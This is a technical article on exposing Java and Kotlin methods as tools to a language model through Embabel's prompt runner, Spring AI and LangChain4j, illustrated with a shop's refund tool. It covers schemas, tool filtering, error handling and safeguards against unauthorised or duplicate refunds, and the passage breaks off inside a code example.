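# Giving a language model Java and Kotlin tools through a prompt runner, and the safety consequences

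## What a tool call is and what a prompt runner does

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a database connection, charge a credit card or send an email. Tool calling is a convention that lets a model trigger such actions through a program. The program describes some of its functions to the model, the model replies with the name of one and its arguments, and the program runs that function and returns the result to the model as text. Each function described this way is a tool, and the model's request to run it is a tool call.

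Java and Kotlin developers seldom write the code for this exchange themselves, because several libraries for the Java virtual machine (JVM), the platform on which both languages usually run, handle it. Spring AI and LangChain4j are general libraries for connecting programs to models. Embabel is an agent framework, so it also organises the larger task that each model call is part of. Embabel's prompt runner is the object that holds the tools for the model and sends it the prompt.

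Developers first got language models to use tools through prompting alone, with a technique called ReAct (short for Reason + Act). The prompt asked the model to alternate between written reasoning and lines that named an action, and the surrounding program found those lines and carried out the actions. From 2023, model providers built function calling into their interfaces, so that a program could send tool definitions separately from the prompt and get a structured request back. Johnson, Hein-Heifetz and colleagues, in the reference manual for Embabel 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT (a development build), trace present-day tools to ReAct and, before that, to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

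### From text to a running method

For example, a shop might have a support assistant on its website. The shop's Java application uses an order database and an account with a payment provider, and its developers have given the assistant two tools. `lookUpOrder` takes an order number and returns what the customer bought, what it cost and whether it arrived. `issueRefund` takes an order number and an amount and refunds that amount to the customer's card. A customer writes that order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

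The application sends the model a request that contains the customer's message and the definitions of both tools. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types. The model may answer in plain text straight away. It may also return a tool call, which in simplified form looks like this:

```json
{ "name": "lookUpOrder", "arguments": { "orderNumber": "4417" } }
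```

At this point the application has received only a short piece of data, and no method has run. The application has to find the method with that name, convert the arguments into Java values and invoke it. It then sends a second request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and its result. The model now has the order details and might return a call to `issueRefund` for 24.90 euros. The application repeats the cycle, called the tool loop, by running that method and reporting the result, and the model then writes a reply to the customer.

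The trace in LangChain4j's *Tools (Function Calling)* has the same structure and also shows why developers use tools. Without tools, the model in the example gives the square root of 475695037565 as "approximately 689710", which is off by more than three. In the second version, the request includes a `squareRoot` tool. The model returns a call with the number as its argument, and the program computes 689706.486532 with Java's maths library. The model then copies that figure into its answer without doing the arithmetic itself.

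A model may not use a tool it is offered. Models differ, according to LangChain4j, in how reliably they pick the right tool and fill in its arguments, and some do not support tools at all. The shop's assistant could tell the customer that a parcel has arrived without requesting `lookUpOrder`. Some models can also return several tool calls in one response. These calls usually carry identifiers so that the application can match each result to its request, but some providers omit the identifiers.

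### The prompt runner in Embabel

Embabel divides an agent's work into actions, which are ordinary methods that each perform one step. A planner puts the actions in order by looking at what each one needs and what it produces. The planner is a conventional search algorithm and uses no language model. Some actions contain only normal code, such as a call to an existing service. An action that needs a model obtains a prompt runner, adds tools to it and asks for a result:

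```java
@Action
public SupportReply answer(CustomerMessage message, OperationContext context) {
    return context.ai()
        .withDefaultLlm()
        .withToolObject(orderTools)
        .createObject("Help this customer: " + message.text(), SupportReply.class);
}
```

The framework supplies the `OperationContext` parameter, which gives the action access to models. `withDefaultLlm()` returns a prompt runner for the default model set in the application's configuration. `orderTools` is a tool object, an instance whose annotated methods become tools. In this example, it has the two methods from the shop. `createObject` sends the prompt and converts the model's final answer into a `SupportReply`, a class the developer defined. An action that needs only a string would use `generateText` instead. The Kotlin version differs only in syntax.

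Johnson and colleagues recommend that application code make all its model calls through the `PromptRunner` interface. One runner can serve several prompts with the same model, settings and tool groups. A tool group is a named set of tools that the action requests by role. According to Embabel's *PromptRunner*, the API page for version 1.0.0, runners are immutable, so methods such as `withToolObject` return a new runner instead of changing the existing one. If one action adds `issueRefund` for a single prompt, other code that uses the original runner does not get that tool. The shop could sort incoming messages by topic with no tools attached, and attach tools only in the action that answers the customer.

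The model writes JSON for both `createObject` and a tool call, so the two are easy to confuse. With `createObject`, the JSON is the model's answer. Embabel turns it into a Java object and checks it against any validation rules on the class. If the check fails, Embabel asks the model once more, and if the second attempt fails, it throws an exception. None of this affects the shop's orders or money. A tool call happens before the model has finished its answer, and it runs a method.

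Developers can use this difference. The shop's assistant could have no refund tool and instead return a `RefundProposal` object with an order number, an amount and a reason. A second action, written in plain Java, would then check the proposal and either pay the refund or reject it. The model would still influence the refund, but it could not start a payment in the middle of a conversation. The shop would lose some flexibility, because the assistant could no longer issue the refund and confirm it to the customer within the same model interaction.

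Spring AI and LangChain4j have close counterparts to the prompt runner. Spring AI's is `ChatClient`, which its *Chat Client API* describes as a fluent interface, meaning that developers chain method calls to add a prompt and tools and then request the content of the answer. LangChain4j's is the AI Service. The developer declares a Java interface for the conversation, LangChain4j implements it, and the program supplies the tools when it creates the service. Neither counterpart depends on a planner such as Embabel's.

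### Reading and changing

The model receives a name, a description and an input schema for each of the shop's two tools, and nothing in the format of a tool call marks `issueRefund` as the one that moves money. Spring AI's *Tool Calling*, which covers version 2.0, distinguishes tools that retrieve information, such as customer records, from tools that take action, such as booking a flight or updating a record. Tools that take action have side effects, which are lasting changes such as a database write, a payment or a sent message.

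If the model looks up the wrong order, it can look again, and the mistake usually causes only a wasted request or a confused reply, but if it refunds the wrong order, a person has to notice the error and try to recover the money.

Whether a tool only reads data or also changes something depends on the individual method, but developers often give the model whole objects. The first example in Spring AI's guide is a class, `DateTimeTools`, with one tool method that returns the current time and another that sets an alarm. A single call to `.tools(new DateTimeTools())` offers both. Setting an alarm is fairly harmless, but a developer who grouped the shop's tools the same way would put `lookUpOrder` and `issueRefund` in one class because both concern orders. An action that only needed to answer "where is my parcel?" would then also let the model issue refunds.

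Tools that only read data also need care. Whatever `lookUpOrder` returns becomes part of the model's input and can appear in the reply or in the arguments of the next tool call. If the method accepts any order number and returns the full record, a customer who enters someone else's number may receive that person's address. The record may also contain text that a stranger wrote, which a model can treat as instructions.

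Some tools fall between the two. One example in the Embabel manual is a method that finds a customer by number and adds the customer to the blackboard, the memory shared by the actions of one agent run. The method writes nothing to the database, so it has no side effect on the definition above. But Embabel's planner uses the blackboard to determine which actions can run next, so the lookup may allow an action that does write something. A developer who sorts tools by their effects therefore has to consider at least the next actions a tool's result could allow, as well as what the tool itself does.

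### Tools inside the application and tools elsewhere

`lookUpOrder` and `issueRefund` are methods in the shop's own program. They run in the same JVM process as the prompt runner and can use the application's database connections, security settings and objects in memory. In Embabel such tools are often methods on domain objects, the classes that represent parts of the business, such as a customer or an order. Johnson and colleagues point out the advantage that the object can hold information that never reaches the model. An `Order` object could keep the reference to the customer's card in a private field and use it when a refund method runs, while the model receives only the order number and a confirmation.

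Other tools run in a separate process. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which one program offers tools and another discovers and calls them. Suppose the shop's parcel carrier runs an MCP server with a `trackParcel` tool. The shop's application connects to the server, obtains the tool's definition and includes it in the request to the model along with its own tools. When the model returns a call to `trackParcel`, the application forwards the call to the carrier's server and passes the result back to the model. The shop could also run an MCP server itself, even as a local program that its application starts. In Embabel, tool groups often use tools from MCP servers. For example, an action can specify the "web" tools, and the configuration determines which search service provides them.

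Local and remote tools look the same to the model. In Spring AI 2.0 they also share one Java interface, so the code that runs the tool loop treats them alike. The developer still has to distinguish between them. The shop's programmers can read `issueRefund`, test it and add a check to it. They cannot do that with the carrier's tool, because its behaviour depends on code that the carrier controls. Calling the carrier's tool also sends the arguments that the model writes outside the shop's systems. Spring AI's guide therefore advises developers to restrict which tools from an MCP server they pass on.

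### How much access the model has

The guide also reassures readers about security: "The model never receives direct access to the APIs behind your tools". According to the guide, this is because the application runs every tool, while the model can only request a call and provide arguments.

This description of the mechanism is correct, and it has some value. The shop's model never has the key to the payment provider's API and has no network connection to it. It also cannot add new operations. If it returned a call to `deleteAllOrders`, the application would find no such tool to run. Because each tool call arrives as data, the application can always refuse it. A program that let a model write arbitrary database commands and then ran them would lose most of this protection.

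An application can refuse to run a tool call, but by default it does not use that opportunity. In Spring AI 2.0, `ChatClient` automatically installs the `ToolCallingAdvisor`, which runs the tool loop. When the model's response contains a tool call, the advisor passes it to another component, which finds the matching tool and executes it. AI Services in LangChain4j also run the requested method automatically. In Embabel's examples, the action likewise passes its tools to the prompt runner and gets a finished object back. LangChain4j's lower-level `ChatModel` interface instead returns the tool calls to the developer, who must write the code that executes them.

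Suppose the body of `issueRefund` is one line that forwards the order number and the amount to the payment provider. With automatic execution, the money is sent once the model chooses those two values. The provider receives a request with the shop's valid credentials and cannot tell that a model picked the amount. The guide's word "direct" accurately describes how the parts connect, since the model has no direct access to the payment API, but the model can still refund any order for any sum the provider will accept, in effect using the shop's own authority.

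That limit has to come from code between the tool call and its effect. The simplest place for it is the tool method, which can check the amount against the price the customer paid, and the order's owner against the logged-in customer. The application can also execute tool calls itself. Spring AI 2.0 lets developers switch off the automatic loop for one request or for the whole application, and its guide gives an external approval step as one reason to do so. However, a hand-written loop outside the framework loses the built-in monitoring and the other components that attach to the loop, and for most purposes the guide recommends a custom component inside the framework's loop instead. In Embabel, a developer can wrap one tool in another that intervenes before the original runs.

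Johnson and colleagues consider it dangerous to give even the best model write access to sensitive systems such as databases, and they cite safer integration with those systems as one reason to use an agent framework. A refund tool is a narrow form of write access, and the body of the method determines how narrow. The one-line version lets the model refund any order in the shop, while a version with the two checks lets it refund only the orders of the customer in the conversation, and no more than that customer paid.

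## Turning Java and Kotlin methods into tools

A developer turns a method into a tool in Embabel by annotating it and passing an instance of its class to a prompt runner. An annotation is a label in the source code that other software can read while the program runs. The class doesn't need one. Embabel recognises its own annotation, `@LlmTool`, and Spring AI's `@Tool`. Johnson and colleagues suggest `@Tool` for developers who already know Spring AI, and `@LlmTool` for those who want annotations without tying their tools to Spring AI.

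In Java, the shop's two tools could look like this:

```java
public class OrderTools {

    private final OrderService orders;

    public OrderTools(OrderService orders) {
        this.orders = orders;
    }

    @LlmTool(description = "Find an order. Returns items, price and delivery status.")
    public OrderSummary lookUpOrder(
            @LlmTool.Param(description = "Order number, e.g. 4417") String orderNumber) {
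        return orders.summary(orderNumber);
    }

    @LlmTool(description = "Refund all or part of an order to the customer's card.")
    public String issueRefund(
            @LlmTool.Param(description = "Order number, e.g. 4417") String orderNumber,
            @LlmTool.Param(description = "Amount in euros, e.g. 24.90") BigDecimal amount,
            @LlmTool.Param(description = "Reason, for the shop's records",
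                           required = false) String reason) {
        return orders.refund(orderNumber, amount, reason);
    }
}
```

The Kotlin version is shorter:

```kotlin
class OrderTools(private val orders: OrderService) {

    @LlmTool(description = "Find an order. Returns items, price and delivery status.")
    fun lookUpOrder(
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Order number, e.g. 4417") orderNumber: String,
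    ): OrderSummary = orders.summary(orderNumber)

    @LlmTool(description = "Refund all or part of an order to the customer's card.")
    fun issueRefund(
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Order number, e.g. 4417") orderNumber: String,
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Amount in euros, e.g. 24.90") amount: BigDecimal,
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Reason, for the shop's records",
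                       required = false) reason: String?,
    ): String = orders.refund(orderNumber, amount, reason)
}
```

`OrderService` stands for the shop's existing code, and its `refund` method is a natural place to check the amount and the order's owner. The action that answers the customer passes `new OrderTools(orderService)` to `withToolObject`. Embabel then searches the object's class for annotated methods and makes one tool from each. The tool's name is the method name, unless the developer sets the annotation's `name` attribute. The description comes from the annotation, and the input schema from the method's parameters. Embabel sends the name, description and schema to the model with the prompt, while the `OrderTools` instance stays in the JVM.

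### What goes into the input schema

In simplified form, the schema for `issueRefund` is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "orderNumber": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. 4417" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros, e.g. 24.90" },
    "reason": { "type": "string", "description": "Reason, for the shop's records" }
  },
  "required": ["orderNumber", "amount"]
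}
```

The schema describes only the arguments and does not limit the amount. `BigDecimal` becomes `number`, so the schema accepts both -50 and 1,000,000.

Annotating parameters is optional. According to Embabel's *LlmTool* API page, the parameter annotation only adds a description and marks whether the argument is required. Without it, the model has to work from the parameter's name and type. The name `amount` doesn't show whether the shop counts in euros or cents, and a model that wrongly guesses cents would request a refund of 2490 euros for a 24.90 euro order. Unless the build sets the `-parameters` option, Java compilers also discard parameter names, and code that inspects the method finds names such as `arg0` instead. Standard Spring Boot builds set the option, but a build that a developer configured by hand may not.

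Most types work as parameters, including numbers, enums, lists, maps and the application's own classes. For a collection, the developer should declare the type of its elements. If a Java method takes a `List<Item>`, Embabel uses the element type to write the schema and to convert the model's JSON into `Item` objects. With a plain `List`, Embabel has no element type to convert to.

Johnson and colleagues also quote Spring AI's list of types that do not work as parameters or return values of tool methods. It covers `Optional`, asynchronous types such as `CompletableFuture`, reactive types such as `Flow` and `Mono`, and function types such as `Supplier`. Java repositories often return `Optional<Order>` from a lookup, so the developer has to unwrap the value in the tool method and choose what to return when the order does not exist. A tool method can return nothing, but the framework must be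 able to serialise any value it does return, that is, write it out as text for the model.

Developers can also use types to limit the arguments a model can pass to a tool. The example tool in Embabel's *Agent Design* is a method called `build`, which takes a command as a string and uses it to build a software project. The model can put any text in that string. If the method instead took an enum with the values `COMPILE` and `TEST`, the model could choose only between those two, because no other text would convert to a value of the enum.

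### Optional arguments and Kotlin types

Arguments are required by default. In `OrderTools`, `required = false` makes `reason` optional, so the model may leave it out and the method has to handle a missing value. An optional number in Java should be an `Integer`, because an `int` cannot hold null.

Kotlin's nullable types and default values may not be enough to make a tool parameter optional. A type with a question mark, such as `String?`, accepts null, and a default is written as in `reason: String = "not given"`. Both depend on the Kotlin compiler, which checks for nulls and fills in defaults where Kotlin code calls the method. A framework calls the method through reflection, which inspects and invokes code at run time, and it has to use Kotlin's own reflection features to take defaults into account. Embabel has separate tool classes for Java and Kotlin methods, but its documented setting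 for both is `required`. Setting it explicitly and making the type nullable, as in the Kotlin class above, avoids relying on how a particular release interprets a question mark or a default.

Developers should be careful with optional arguments on tools that have side effects. If `amount` were optional and defaulted to the full price, a model that omitted the argument would issue the largest refund the order allows.

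A unit test can check the input schema that the model will receive. Embabel's `toJsonSchema` method returns this schema as JSON text, so the test can compare it with a saved copy and fail when someone changes a parameter.

### Tools without annotations

If there is no suitable method to annotate, or the tool should exist for only one request, Embabel lets the developer build the tool in code. `Tool.create` in Java and `Tool.of` in Kotlin take a name, a description, a list of parameters and a function, which receives the arguments as a JSON string and must parse them itself. Helper methods define string, integer and floating-point parameters, and a string parameter can have a list of allowed values. If a developer constructs a parameter directly without a description, Embabel uses the parameter's name instead.

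`Tool.fromFunction` suits tools with more complex input. The developer supplies one class for the input and one for the output. Embabel generates the schema from the input class, converts the arguments into an instance of it, and serialises the result. This is how the shop could offer a refund for the order under discussion and no other:

```java
record RefundRequest(BigDecimal amount, String reason) {}

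Tool refundThisOrder = Tool.fromFunction(
    "refundThisOrder",
    "Refund all or part of the order under discussion. Amount in euros.",
    RefundRequest.class,
    String.class,
    input -> orders.refund(order.number(), input.amount(), input.reason())
);
```

The action loads `order` and checks that it belongs to the logged-in customer before adding the tool with `withTool(refundThisOrder)`. `RefundRequest` has no field for the order number, so the schema has none either, and the model cannot choose a different order. The model still chooses the amount, so the `refund` method has to check it.

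Embabel can also pass values such as a login token to a tool through a parameter that it leaves out of the schema, a mechanism that belongs with permission checks.

### Choosing and renaming tools

By default, `withToolObject` offers all annotated methods of the object. To offer fewer, the developer wraps the object in a `ToolObject`. As Embabel's *ToolObject* describes the class in version 0.5.0, it holds one or more objects with a filter and a naming strategy. An action that answers questions about parcels could use it to leave out refunds:

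```java
.withToolObject(
    new ToolObject(orderTools)
        .withFilter(name -> name.equals("lookUpOrder")))
```

Listing the methods to keep is safer than listing the ones to remove. If the filter only excluded `issueRefund` and a colleague later added `cancelOrder` to the class, the parcel action would offer cancellation as well. The filter above would leave it out. But that filter compares strings, so if someone renames `lookUpOrder`, it no longer matches and the action loses its only tool.

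The naming strategy is a function that turns each method name into the name the model receives. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a calculator service's tools get the prefix `calc_`, and a filter keeps only methods whose names start with `compute`. The filter tests the original name, before Embabel adds the prefix.

Prefixes help prevent name collisions. A tool call identifies its tool by name alone, so if two tools have the same name, the call does not show which one to run. Collisions happen easily when two unrelated classes each have a method called `search`. Java also allows several methods in one class to have the same name if their parameters differ, and their default tool names then clash.

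With domain objects, a name collision can be more harmful. Suppose the shop's `Order` class has an annotated `cancel()` method with no parameters, and a customer asks about two orders. If the action adds both objects, the model is offered two tools called `cancel` with the same description and an empty schema. The result depends on the framework and its version. The framework may reject the request, keep only one tool, or send both to the model provider. If it keeps only one, the model could cancel the wrong order. Giving each object its own prefix, such as `order4417_`, avoids the problem. If the clash is between methods of different classes, setting the `name` attribute also works.

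Embabel has an option called tool chaining, which turns an object's annotated methods into tools after another tool returns that object. If tools return several objects of the same type, only the methods of the latest one remain active, according to Johnson and colleagues' documentation for version 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT. A model that fetches order 4417 and then order 4420 can therefore cancel only 4420, even if the customer asked it to compare the two and cancel the first.

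### Methods that become tools by accident

Tool methods can have any visibility, and they can also be static or belong to inner classes. Java and Kotlin developers use `private` to keep a method for internal use, but it doesn't stop a model from calling a tool method. The keyword only prevents code in other classes from calling the method by name, and a framework can still reach it through reflection.

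Suppose a developer moves part of `issueRefund` into a private helper that pays out without checking the price, and copies the annotation along with the code. The helper is now a tool, and the model can call it directly to refund any amount. A reviewer should look for the annotation rather than rely on `private` to block the model, because `withToolObject` exposes annotated methods even if they are private and leaves out unannotated ones even if they are public.

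Private tools can also bypass permission checks in Spring applications. Spring often wraps an object in a proxy, a stand-in that runs extra code around each call, such as a permission check or a database transaction. Embabel supports proxies that Spring creates as subclasses of the original class. It finds the annotations on the original class and calls the tool through the proxy, so the extra code runs. However, a subclass cannot override a private method, so the proxy cannot add a permission check to a private tool. Final classes and methods do not work with these proxies either, which particularly affects Kotlin because it makes classes and methods final unless the developer marks them `open` or uses a compiler plugin to do so.

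### Tools that go missing without an error

Spring can also build a proxy from an interface. Embabel finds no `@LlmTool` methods on these proxies, so `Tool.safelyFromInstance`, which creates tools from an object's annotated methods, returns an empty list. Johnson and colleagues advise switching Spring to class-based proxies, for example with the setting `spring.aop.proxy-target-class=true`.

According to Embabel's *withToolObject*, the method in version 0.3.0 does nothing and throws no exception if the object is null or has no tool annotations. This is convenient when an action adds an object that may not exist, such as the customer record of a visitor who has not logged in, but it also hides mistakes. A developer may forget the annotation, or may import the wrong one because LangChain4j also has an annotation called `@Tool`. Code that uses LangChain4j's annotation compiles if the project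 includes that library, but Embabel looks for its own annotation and Spring AI's.

The prompt still goes to the model when a tool is missing. If the prompt is to find order 4417 and report when it will arrive, the model can't look up the order and may make up a date. The shop's developers could detect a missing tool at startup by calling `Tool.safelyFromInstance(orderTools)` and stopping the application unless the list contains two tools. Tools also have to be added to each model call that needs them, and the startup check would not detect an action that never adds the object. The developers would have to test the action itself for that.

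### Descriptions as instructions

Like a comment, the text in `@LlmTool` explains what a method does and has no effect on how the method runs, but the model reads it to decide whether to use the tool. Embabel's *description*, an API page for version 0.5.0, calls this text critical for the model to choose correctly. Spring's guide to Spring AI 1.1 recommends a detailed description so that the model can tell "if and when to call this tool".

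Rewording a tool's description can therefore change what the application does. "Refund an order when the customer is unhappy" is likely to lead to many more refunds than "Refund an order that arrived damaged", although the method accepts the same input in both cases. If the shop writes "Use only after a staff member has approved the refund", the model may comply most of the time, but no code checks for the approval. Developers should review a changed description as they would a changed condition in the code, and put any rule that must hold into the method.

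A developer can also leave the description out by mistake. Johnson and colleagues list it as required for `@LlmTool`. In Embabel's *LlmTool* for version 0.3.1, the attribute had no default value, so the compiler rejected an annotation without it. Another edition of the same API page gives an empty string as the default. Under that definition, `@LlmTool` compiles without a description, and the model has to infer the tool's purpose from its name and parameters.

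A tool may need different descriptions in different actions. Embabel's `withDescription` returns a copy of a tool with a new description, and `withNote` returns a copy with a sentence added to the existing one. The action for damaged goods could add a note about photographs while other actions keep the general description. Johnson and colleagues also recommend telling the model in the prompt to use the tools it has. Tool descriptions and prompts go to the model provider, and the model may repeat them to the customer, so neither should contain anything confidential. The model also reads the descriptions of tools from MCP servers, which someone else wrote.

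### Exposing part of a domain object

`OrderTools` exists only to hold tools. Embabel also encourages developers to put tools on domain objects that the application already has. The example in Embabel's *Domain Objects* is a `Customer` entity, a class whose instances the application keeps in a database. In outline, it looks like this:

```java
@Entity
public class Customer {
    // private fields: name, loyaltyLevel, orders

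    @Tool(description = "...")
    public BigDecimal getLoyaltyDiscount() { ... }

    @Tool(description = "...")
    public boolean isPremiumEligible() { ... }

    public void updateLoyaltyLevel() { ... }   // not a tool
}
```

`getLoyaltyDiscount` calculates a discount from the customer's loyalty level and number of orders, and `isPremiumEligible` checks whether the orders total more than 1000. An action that writes a recommendation passes the customer to `withToolObject`, and the model can then call these two methods. It cannot call `updateLoyaltyLevel`, even though the method is public.

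Neither tool takes an argument, so the model can ask for this customer's discount but can't name another customer. `lookUpOrder`, by contrast, accepts any order number the model writes. The two tools return only a percentage or a yes or no to the model, and the list of orders stays in the application. But if the action loads the wrong customer, the tools return that person's details.

Johnson and colleagues describe exposing methods through annotations as "safe, explicit and controlled". It is explicit because a developer has to mark each method, but its safety depends on which methods they mark, and the same manual advises thinking carefully before exposing any that change state or have side effects. Domain objects also appear in many parts of an application, so adding a tool to one extends what agents can do, which Johnson and colleagues count as a benefit. But if someone annotates `updateLoyaltyLevel`,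 every action that already passes a customer to the model without a filter will offer the new tool, even though nobody has edited or reviewed those actions. A `ToolObject` that lists the permitted methods prevents this.

Embabel's documentation contradicts itself on whether developers have to add a domain object before the model can use its tool methods. According to *Agent Design*, an action's prompt automatically includes the tool methods on all domain objects, and developers can add further tools. But in the domain objects chapter of the manual for 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT, Johnson and colleagues write that even annotated methods stay hidden unless the developer adds the object with `withToolObject`. They repeat in the troubleshooting chapter that developers must add tools explicitly to each model call. The rule to follow for that version is to add them explicitly. *Agent Design* has no version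 number and may describe an earlier release.

The difference matters for older applications. Under the automatic rule, an annotated refund method on `Order` would be available in any action that works with an order and prompts a model, including one that only sorts messages by topic. A team using an older release can check whether this rule applies by running an action that receives an annotated object but does not add it, then inspecting the tools in the request to the model. Tool chaining also makes an object's methods available without adding that particular object, but only if the developer has enabled chaining for the prompt.

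### Registration in Spring AI and LangChain4j

Spring AI and LangChain4j also build tools from annotated methods, with these names:

| Framework | Method annotation | Parameter annotation | Where the developer adds the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embabel | `@LlmTool`, or Spring AI's `@Tool` | `@LlmTool.Param` with `@LlmTool` | `withToolObject` on the prompt runner |
| Spring AI | `@Tool` | `@ToolParam` | `tools` on a `ChatClient` request |
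| LangChain4j | its own `@Tool` | `@P` | when creating the AI Service |

LangChain4j creates a specification from the method's name, parameters and annotations and sends it to the model, according to the API page *Annotation Type Tool* for the old version 0.33.0. Spring AI, like Embabel, treats all parameters as required by default, but it lets the developer make one optional by setting `required = false` in `@ToolParam` or marking the parameter `@Nullable`.

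Spring AI can also make a tool from a method that has no annotation. `MethodToolCallback` is meant for classes whose source the developer does not control and for tools defined at runtime. The developer looks up the method by name, writes a description for it and supplies the object to call it on. Searching a Spring AI application for `@Tool` therefore does not find every method the model can call. The same is true of Embabel's `Tool.create` and `Tool.fromFunction`, because the function in such a tool can call any method it has access to.

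The frameworks also differ in how long a tool stays available. Embabel and Spring AI let a developer add `issueRefund` for one prompt or request, while the tools of a LangChain4j AI Service are normally available in every conversation that uses the service. With LangChain4j, the shop could prevent refunds during parcel enquiries by creating one service with only `lookUpOrder` and another with both tools.

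## What happens when the model calls a tool

The refund for order 4417 takes three requests to the model and two method calls. The model returns a tool call for `lookUpOrder` after the first request, a tool call for `issueRefund` after the second, and the reply to the customer after the third.

Each request repeats the tool definitions and all the earlier messages, because the model keeps nothing between requests. Between requests, the application finds the tool, converts the arguments, runs the method and turns the return value into text. If a step fails, the framework usually either throws an exception, which stops the loop, or sends the model a description of the error and continues.

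The call to `issueRefund` looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_2",
  "name": "issueRefund",
  "arguments": "{\"orderNumber\": \"4417\", \"amount\": 24.90, \"reason\": \"Cracked lid\"}"
}
```

Many providers deliver the arguments as a string, as here, and nothing guarantees that the string contains valid JSON.

### Finding the tool

The application looks for `issueRefund` among the tools it offered. If the model has written the name of a tool that doesn't exist, such as `refundOrder`, no method runs. According to LangChain4j's guide to tools, the library throws an exception by default, which ends the conversation with the model. A developer can instead supply a function that returns a message such as "there is no tool called refundOrder", and the model can then try another name.

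Embabel's correction policy also suggests a tool name. According to the *AutoCorrectionPolicy* API page for version 0.5.0, the policy first ignores capital letters and punctuation, so `issue_refund` matches `issueRefund`. If that fails, it compares the parts of the names using the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both names. `refundOrder` and `issueRefund` share one of three distinct parts, so their score is one third. Embabel sends the error and the suggestion to the model, which has to make a new call. After several consecutive failures, Embabel throws a `ToolNotFoundException`. In version 0.3.5-SNAPSHOT, *ToolLoopConfiguration* sets the limit at three.

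A suggestion can point to a more dangerous tool than the one the model asked for. For example, the model might invent `refundStatus` to check whether a refund has gone through, when the closest name in the shop's list is `issueRefund`. If the names are similar enough to trigger a suggestion, the model's request for information returns the name of a tool that pays out money.

Sometimes the tool exists but cannot run yet. With tool chaining in version 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT, the model can call an order's `cancel` method before any tool has returned an order. Johnson and colleagues explain that Embabel then returns a "not available yet" message, so the model can fetch the order first.

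### Converting the arguments

Next, the framework turns the string into Java or Kotlin values. `orderNumber` becomes a `String`, `amount` a `BigDecimal` and `reason` a `String` or null. The string may not be valid JSON, for example because the model reached its output limit halfway through. It may also be valid but lack `amount`, or contain the text "24,90", which Java cannot read as a number because of the comma.

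The schema's `required` list shows which arguments the model should include. Some providers can force the model's output to match the schema, but otherwise a call with a missing argument can reach the application. What happens then depends partly on the language. Many Java programs read JSON with the Jackson library. By default, Jackson turns a missing `amount` in the `RefundRequest` record into null, and the tool's function still runs. Jackson's Kotlin module instead throws an exception if the type doesn't allow null. So the Java function needs its own null check, especially if the code it calls treats null as "refund the full price".

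A tool from `Tool.create`, which parses the string itself, has to handle all these cases. For any Embabel tool, a unit test can check them without a model, because the tool has a `call` method that accepts the JSON string:

```java
Tool.Result result = refundThisOrder.call("{\"amount\": \"24,90\"}");
```

The test should confirm that `OrderService` never received a refund request. It also shows whether the release in use returns an error result or throws an exception when it cannot convert the arguments.

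LangChain4j has separate handlers for argument errors and for exceptions from the tool method. By default, its AI Services throw an exception when they cannot read the arguments, but when the tool method throws an exception, they send that exception's message to the model. Either handler can throw an exception or return text for the model.

A conversion error occurs before the method runs, so the model can safely retry with corrected JSON. Retrying after an exception from the method is riskier because the money may already have left the shop's account. By default, LangChain4j stops the loop after a conversion error and lets the model retry after an exception. For `issueRefund`, the shop would do better to reverse these defaults.

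### What the model gets back

Once the arguments have the right types, the framework invokes the method. Tools in Embabel can return three types of result, which Embabel's *Tools*, a documentation page without a version number, lists as text, artifact and error:

```java
Tool.Result.text("Refunded 24.90 euros for order 4417.");
Tool.Result.withArtifact("Order 4417: teapot, 24.90 euros, delivered.", order);
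Tool.Result.error("The refund did not go through.", exception);
```

Most tools return text. An artifact result combines text for the model with an object for the application, such as a file or an order. The wrapper `Tool.publishToBlackboard` puts that object on the blackboard, where later actions can find it. An error result reports that the call failed.

Embabel often creates these results for developers. A function passed to `Tool.fromFunction` can return a string, which goes to the model unchanged, or another object, which Embabel converts to JSON. If the function throws an exception, Embabel normally converts it into an error result.

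Automatic conversion makes it easy to send too much data. `lookUpOrder` returns only an `OrderSummary`. If it returned the shop's `Order` entity instead, the JSON would normally include every property with a public getter, possibly including the customer's address, the payment provider's reference and staff notes about earlier complaints. All of it would reach the model provider, and perhaps the customer. Any getter added to `Order` later would also add its property to the result, even if nobody changed the tool. A small class such as `OrderSummary` prevents this, and so does an artifact result if its text contains only what the model needs.

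Exceptions can disclose internal data too. The message from a failed database connection may contain the server's address and account name, and an SQL error may contain table names or part of a query. A customer can sometimes cause such errors on purpose, for instance by putting a quotation mark in an order number. The tool method can catch the exception, write the details to the application's log and return a fixed sentence with a reference number. Staff can then find the cause, and the model receives no internal details that it could repeat.

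The text also has to be accurate, because the model usually has no other evidence of what happened. Some payment libraries report a declined refund through a status field instead of throwing an exception. If `issueRefund` ignores that field and always returns "Refund processed", the model will tell the customer the money is on its way even when the refund was declined.

### Errors that lead to a second payment

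Returning errors to the model often helps. If the model passes "#4417" and the tool returns the error "Order numbers contain only digits", the model can correct the call without involving the customer.

The same behaviour can cause a duplicate refund. Suppose the payment provider refunds 24.90 euros, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The shop's code throws a timeout exception, and Embabel turns it into an error result. The model receives only the error, so it may call `issueRefund` again, which would give the customer 49.80 euros in total.

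Timeouts in the framework create a similar problem. Embabel can run several tool calls in parallel, and the settings for version 0.3.5-SNAPSHOT allow 30 seconds for each tool and 60 seconds for the whole batch. A timeout limits how long the loop waits, but it doesn't show whether the provider made the payment, so a slow refund may still go through after the loop stops waiting.

Tool methods can reduce the risk by returning messages that make clear whether any money could have moved. "No refund made: the amount is higher than the price" allows the model to try a smaller amount. After a timeout, "Refund status unknown, a member of staff will check" is better because it gives the model no reason to repeat the call. The model can still ignore that message, so the refund code itself has to prevent duplicate payments, usually with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment provider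 recognise a repeated request.

Models also repeat calls that succeeded. Embabel's documentation mentions weaker models, including qwen and gpt-oss, that request the same tool again and again although its result is already in the conversation. `OneShotPerLoopTool` addresses this in code. It wraps a tool, passes on the first call in a loop and answers every later one with a fixed message telling the model to use the earlier result. The developer adds a sentence of advice to the message:

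```kotlin
val refundOnce = OneShotPerLoopTool(
    delegate = refundThisOrder,
    advice = "Tell the customer what happened to the refund.",
)

context.ai()
    .withDefaultLlm()
    .withToolCallContext(
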